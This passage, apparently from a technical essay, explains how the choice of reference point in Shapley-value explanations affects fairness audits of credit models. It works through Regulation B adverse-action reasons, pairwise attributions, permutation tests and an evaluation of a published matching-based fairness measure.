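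Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) give a medical example in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They trained a neural network on a US health survey to predict who would die within fifteen years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man using two sets of references. With people of all ages and both sexes as references, age and sex had large attributions. With older men as references, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more, because the man was active and older men are less active than the general population. Chen and colleagues argue that the second comparison is closer to what an epidemiologist would want to know, and recommend grouping references by meaningful features that nobody can change, such as age and sex.

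They also tested the two kinds of explanation by replacing features with the average older man's values, in order of attribution. The attributions that used older men as the reference point predicted the changes in output better. This is expected, because the replacement values also came from older men. The test therefore shows that these attributions explain differences from that reference point well, but not that they are better in general.

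Two such answers are hard to compare. Suppose a researcher explained the network's prediction for an equally active older woman, using other older women as the reference group, and found a smaller attribution for physical activity. The network might give activity less weight for women, or older women might be more active on average.

### Identical files, different reasons

The same mistake can affect what a lender tells rejected applicants. Suppose a lender gives everyone one point per thousand dollars of income and five points per year of credit history, and approves applicants with at least 90 points. Two applicants from different groups both earn $48,000 and have six years of history, so both score 78 and are turned down. The lender explains each decision by comparing the applicant with the average for their own group.

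| Applicant | Group average | Income | History | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000, 9 years | −2 | −15 | History |
| B | $55,000, 7 years | −7 | −5 | Income |

A's letter lists a short credit history as the main problem, and B's lists a low income. But each needs 12 more points, and either could get them from $12,000 of extra income or about two and a half more years of history. An auditor who collected many such letters might conclude that the lender judges one group on history and the other on income.

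US lenders have to give rejected applicants specific reasons, or tell them they can ask for some. The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to select reasons from a credit score. The lender can pick the factors where the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. For a linear score, these shortfalls are attributions with the average applicant as the reference point. Neither method uses a separate average for each demographic group.

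The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. Group averages would often fail this condition. If the two groups in the example are equally large, the average applicant earns $52,500 and has eight years of history, and both rejected applicants get −4.5 for income and −10 for history. History is then the main reason for both, while B's letter put income first. A letter could list both features here, but a real model may have dozens, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The reference point can therefore determine which reasons an applicant sees.

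Lenders have a lot of choice among the permitted comparisons, and their choice can change which factor contributes most to an applicant's shortfall. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Late payments contributed most when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, but revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison group was passing applicants whose payment histories were closer to the applicant's and who used 27% of their credit on average.

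Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, list further options for the reference point. A lender can use the best or the median values among acceptable applicants, the closest point at which the applicant would have passed, or the closest such point that changes only features the applicant can improve. The closest point differs between applicants, which Nair and colleagues say may be hard to explain to customers. But if the lender calculates it only from the contents of the file, two identical files still get the same reference and the same reasons. If the lender instead chooses the reference by demographic group, applicants from different groups with identical files can get different references and different reasons.

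### What makes a comparison invalid

A comparison of explanations works as a fairness test in one ideal case. Two people from different groups have the same values for every feature except group, and the auditor explains both scores exactly, with the same method and the same reference point. A group-blind model gives both people the same score, and their scores would still match if the auditor replaced the same features for both with the reference values. Their attributions must therefore be equal, however complicated the model is, so any difference between them would prove that the model isn't group-blind.

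Real audits depart from this case in several ways, and each can make the result misleading:

- The reference points differ on a feature that the model uses. The gap then includes a baseline term, which depends on the groups' data. Equal averages are not enough when features interact, because two background samples can have the same averages but combine the features differently.
- The two people differ on a feature that the model uses. One formula gives different attributions to different inputs, including any feature that the auditor left out of the matching.
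- The model has curves or interactions, and the match is only approximate. The auditor then can't predict the gap that a fair model would produce by multiplying a weight by a difference in inputs. A difference in years of employment, for example, can change the attribution for income.
- The conclusion changes with the shared reference point. Unequal weights produce a gap that grows with the distance from the reference, so the gap can vanish or change sign when the reference moves.
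- The measure normalizes the attributions. Dividing them by their overall size makes the score depend on how far people are from the reference, even in a group-blind linear model. It also hides a lender that gives one group 20% fewer points for everything.
- The audit leaves out the base values. A fixed deduction for one group appears only there, unless group is among the inputs being explained.

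Matching people more closely can hide a model's use of proxies. If two people have the same postcode as well as the same income, the auditor can't tell from comparing them that the model uses postcode as a substitute for race. If the auditor lets the postcodes differ, the comparison includes the effect of that substitution, but also the effect of any legitimate information that postcodes carry. No reference point can separate the two effects, so the auditor has to decide beforehand which features people should match on and be able to defend the list.

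### Trying the measure on a group-blind model

An auditor can find out how much these problems matter before testing the lender's model. They keep the real records, group labels, matched pairs and reference points, but replace the model with one known to weigh features the same way for every group. A good measure should then show no unequal weighting.

The replacement should be a sum of functions of single features, fitted to the lender's scores, so that the same income adds the same number of points for everyone. Removing the group column from a more flexible model is not enough, because that model could still give income less weight in postcodes where most residents belong to one group.

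In the original income example, the group-specific measure fails this test, with a gap of 3 points in A's favour. A shared reference also gives a nonzero gap, −2, but the auditor can trace all of it to the $2,000 difference in income.

The auditor should also deliberately introduce unequal weighting and check that the measure responds. If B's group gets 1.2 points per thousand dollars, the gap from a shared reference of $50,000 widens from −2 to −4.4, while the gap from group-specific references shrinks.

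Subtracting the result for the group-blind model from the result for the real one gives only a rough correction, because the two models will also differ in other ways. For instance, if the fitted model gave everyone 1.1 points per thousand dollars, its group-specific gap would be 3.3 instead of 3.

Such a trial would have been useful for CEC, the score that Popoola and Sheppard based on shared reference points. The rough calculation above suggests that a group-blind model would have scored almost as high on their synthetic data as the ordinary network did.

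### Several shared references

A lender's rejected applicants usually fall below the average applicant on the features that count most, which matters when an auditor compares the reasons in their rejection letters. Suppose the two applicants with $48,000 and six years of history apply to a lender that gives A one point per thousand dollars and B 0.8 points. B then scores 9.6 points lower than A with the same file.

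| Shared reference income | Attributions for income, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 8 and 6.4 | 1.6 |
| $50,000 | −2 and −1.6 | −0.4 |
| $55,000 | −7 and −5.6 | −1.4 |

With either of the higher references, income seems to hurt A more than B, because each missing thousand dollars lowers B's score less. The two reference groups in the commentary on Regulation B will often have higher incomes than rejected applicants, so an auditor who compares the sizes of the reasons in those applicants' letters could reach the wrong conclusion about which group the lender disadvantages.

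An audit should use references on both sides of the people whose predictions it explains, and report the base value for each reference. The choice of reference doesn't matter if the gap stays the same across all of them. If the gap changes, as it does here, the auditor needs to find out whether the cause is unequal weights or interactions between other features.

### The other person as the reference

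The auditor can avoid choosing an outside reference by explaining one member of a matched pair relative to the other. This produces a single set of attributions that adds up to the difference between their scores. Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo developed this calculation to compare a rejected applicant with an accepted one, but it also works for a pair from different groups.

For two features, the calculation needs four scores. Write x₁ and x₂ for A's values and x₁′ and x₂′ for B's. The contribution of the first feature is

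E₁ = ½ [ f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁′, x₂) ] + ½ [ f(x₁, x₂′) − f(x₁′, x₂′) ]

This is the effect of changing the first feature from B's value to A's, averaged over the two values of the second feature. It is the baseline Shapley value with B as the reference point. If A and B have the same value for a feature, both brackets are zero and so is that feature's contribution.

Using one person as the reference for the other solves a problem with outside references. In the score that multiplies income by years in the job, two people both earned $60,000, but one had been in the job for two years and the other for four. With an outside reference, they got different attributions for income. When one of them is the reference for the other, income contributes nothing, and the whole 120-point difference is attributed to years in the job.

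To check for unequal weighting, the auditor should treat group as one of the features, even if the lender keeps two separate formulas. Changing group then means scoring the same record with the other group's formula. The table shows this for A with $60,000 and B with $62,000.

| Lender | A's score minus B's | Due to income | Due to group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per thousand dollars for everyone | −2 | −2 | 0 |
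| 0.8 points for B's group | 10.4 | −1.8 | 12.2 |
| One point for everyone, minus 12 for B's group | 10 | −2 | 12 |

In a group-blind model, changing group never changes a score, so the contribution of group is always zero, even when the model is nonlinear or the match is poor. No part of the score difference can be absorbed into base values. Swapping A and B only reverses the signs of the contributions, whereas in CEC the order of the pair can change the result.

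One pair can't show whether the lender weights income unequally or makes a fixed deduction, since group contributes about 12 points in both cases. A second pair with lower incomes would distinguish them. If A and B both earned $40,000, group would contribute 8 points with unequal weights but still 12 with a fixed deduction.

The number of scores to calculate doubles with each added feature, from four for two features to eight for three. Nair and colleagues show that a model with interactions only between pairs of features takes much less calculation, because each pair needs just four scores. Mixing two people's values can also create impossible records. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat a borrower's card balance, credit limit and utilization as one block, since utilization is the balance divided by the limit. An auditor can swap the whole block, but this gives one combined contribution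 for all three features.

### Changing only the group

If the model takes group as an input, the auditor can change that input in each applicant's record and recalculate the score instead of finding a matched person. Barach's hiring audit does much the same. Repeating the change at several incomes shows whether the effect grows with income, as it does with unequal weights.

If no score changes, the model did not directly use group for those applicants. This result is clearer than a small average gap between two sets of explanations, where positive and negative effects may cancel out. It does not show whether the model uses proxies, because the applicant's postcode and other features stay the same.

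In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanation methods applied to a finished model can never certify that it is procedurally fair. One reason they give is that working out how an explanation would have differed if the person had belonged to another group requires assumptions about causes as well as data. They also cite experiments in which researchers built discriminatory models that looked fair when explained with SHAP and with LIME, another popular method.

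The causal argument is right about proxies, because whether a postcode stands in for race depends on how people came to live where they do, and rescoring cannot settle that. But an auditor who changes the group input and observes the score is running an experiment on the model, and can interpret the result without a theory of society. The remaining limitation is that the test covers only the records the auditor tries.

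### Why shuffling group labels gives the wrong answer

Auditors often use a permutation test to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. They shuffle the group labels many times, recalculate the gap each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the original. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, they call the gap significant.

This procedure is badly misleading for explanations with group-specific reference points. Suppose a group-blind lender gives one point per thousand dollars of income, and two equally large groups average $50,000 and $55,000. If the auditor has many pairs with almost the same income, the average gap in attributions is about 5 points. After a shuffle, each group is a random mixture of the original two, so both average about $52,500, the baseline term disappears, and the gap is close to zero. Since hardly any shuffle would produce a gap of 5,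 the auditor would report strong evidence of unequal weighting.

The test has correctly detected a difference between the groups, but it is a difference in income. Shuffling the labels removes every link between group and the rest of the data, including links that a fair model would leave in place. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*. The usual test examines whether the features and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both groups. If they do, a model will perform equally well for both. But the test can also reject because the features are distributed differently. DiCiccio and colleagues add that open-source fairness software includes permutation tests that are not valid for their stated purpose.

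Shuffling only among people with the same true outcome helps when the groups differ only in how common the outcome is. It still assumes, for example, that borrowers who repay have the same income distribution in both groups. In the earlier covariate-shift example, the average income of those borrowers differed by about $4,000 between groups.

A permutation test can find a difference too often even when the true averages are equal. Suppose one group has 100 people and the other 900, and attributions in the smaller group are three times as spread out. Shuffling gives both groups the same mixture of large and small attributions, which makes the smaller group's average look much more stable than it is. Based on the formulas of DiCiccio and colleagues, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so about 36% of the time.

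Their remedy is to divide the difference by its standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle. In large samples, this brings the rate of false alarms back to 5%. But the corrected test still checks whether the average gap is zero, which is the wrong measure of fairness here because group-specific reference points give even the group-blind lender a real gap of 5 points.

A more suitable test keeps the applicants' records and group labels but retrains the model on artificial outcomes. The auditor fits a group-blind model, uses its predicted probabilities to draw an outcome for each real applicant, and trains the lender's type of model on those outcomes. Repeating the draw and the training a few hundred times shows how large the measure gets when group has no effect of its own on the outcome but the groups' incomes still differ. If the real model's result exceeds almost all of these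 values, it deserves investigation. The group-blind model must describe the real outcomes reasonably well, because a real interaction that it misses could also produce an unusually large result.

### A measure tested on fair and unfair models

Wang and colleagues checked their measure on models they had built to be fair or unfair. The measure picks 50 people at random from each group and matches each of them with the most similar person in the other group, giving 100 pairs. It then compares the two groups' SHAP explanations using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is large when two sets of numbers have different distributions. A permutation test turns this statistic into a p-value, and a model counts as unfair if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The test's shuffling is less of a problem here than when comparing whole groups, because close matching has already removed most of the difference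 in the groups' features.

The fair models used only features whose correlation with the protected attribute was below 0.10, or below 0.20 on two datasets where correlations were generally higher. To build unfair models, the team trained networks on biased data and, on two datasets, also rewarded them slightly for unequal outcomes. The team required the attributions for the protected attribute to help one group and hurt the other. All nine unfair models had p-values of 0.012 or less, while eight of the nine fair models had p-values of 0.94 or more.

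The measure clearly separates the fair models from the unfair ones, but these are easy cases. The fair models lack almost every feature on which the groups differ, so they can't show whether the measure would wrongly flag a group-blind lender that uses income when incomes differ by group. The unfair models use the protected attribute directly. The team confirmed this with SHAP values for that attribute, then also used SHAP values to test the models. No experiment includes a model built to weight an ordinary feature, such as income, differently for each group.

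Another experiment comes closer to deliberately introducing a known effect. The team took logistic regression models, which have one weight per feature, and raised the weight on the protected attribute in 50 small steps. The p-value fell steadily as the weight rose, which shows that the measure responds to a fixed advantage for one group when the protected attribute is among the explained inputs.

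The fair models had p-values near 1 except on German Credit, where the p-value was 0.525. Wang and colleagues attribute this exception to poor matches, but 0.525 is not a sign of unfairness. When a permutation test compares two random samples from the same population, its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The values near 1 on the other datasets probably arise because good matches make the two sets of explanations more alike than random samples would be.

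A p-value is a poor scale for fairness because it also depends on the quality of the matches and the number of pairs. Wang and colleagues say in a companion paper that a model is fairer the closer its p-value is to 1. But in the original experiments, the measure became better at detecting the unfair models as the number of pairs grew, so an auditor could make a lender look fairer by testing fewer people. Reporting the size of the gap in points, with a margin of error, would avoid this.

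Wang and colleagues do not state which background sample they used for SHAP, but their results rule out a separate sample for each group. If SHAP had compared each person only with members of the same group, the protected attribute would never have differed between the person and the references, so its attribution would have been zero. In the unfair models, that attribution instead helped one group and hurt the other.

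The logistic regressions also suggest that SHAP used a shared background sample, because their p-values could hardly have fallen as the weight on the protected attribute rose if its attribution had always been zero. The team repeated that experiment with a method that multiplies each input by the slope of the model's output, and the results rose and fell almost exactly as they did with SHAP. That method implicitly uses zero as the reference for everyone, and zero represents the average person because the team had rescaled every feature to average zero over the dataset. The two methods should agree in this way if SHAP also had a shared reference.

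The companion paper uses no reference points during training. SHAP is too slow to recalculate at every step, so the paper penalises differences between the slopes of the model's output for the two people in each pair. In a linear model with equal weights, the slopes are the same for everyone, whatever their incomes or group averages, so the penalty is zero. It would also be zero for a linear model that deducts 12 points from everyone in one group, because a fixed deduction doesn't affect slopes.

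In the team's neural networks, which were not linear, the penalty reduced the attributions for the protected attribute to nearly zero. Over seven datasets, the average p-value rose from 0.158 to 0.917, and accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%. The average difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions fell from 0.191 to 0.122, but on COMPAS the difference rose from 0.239 to 0.261 even as the p-value rose from 0.619 to 0.982.
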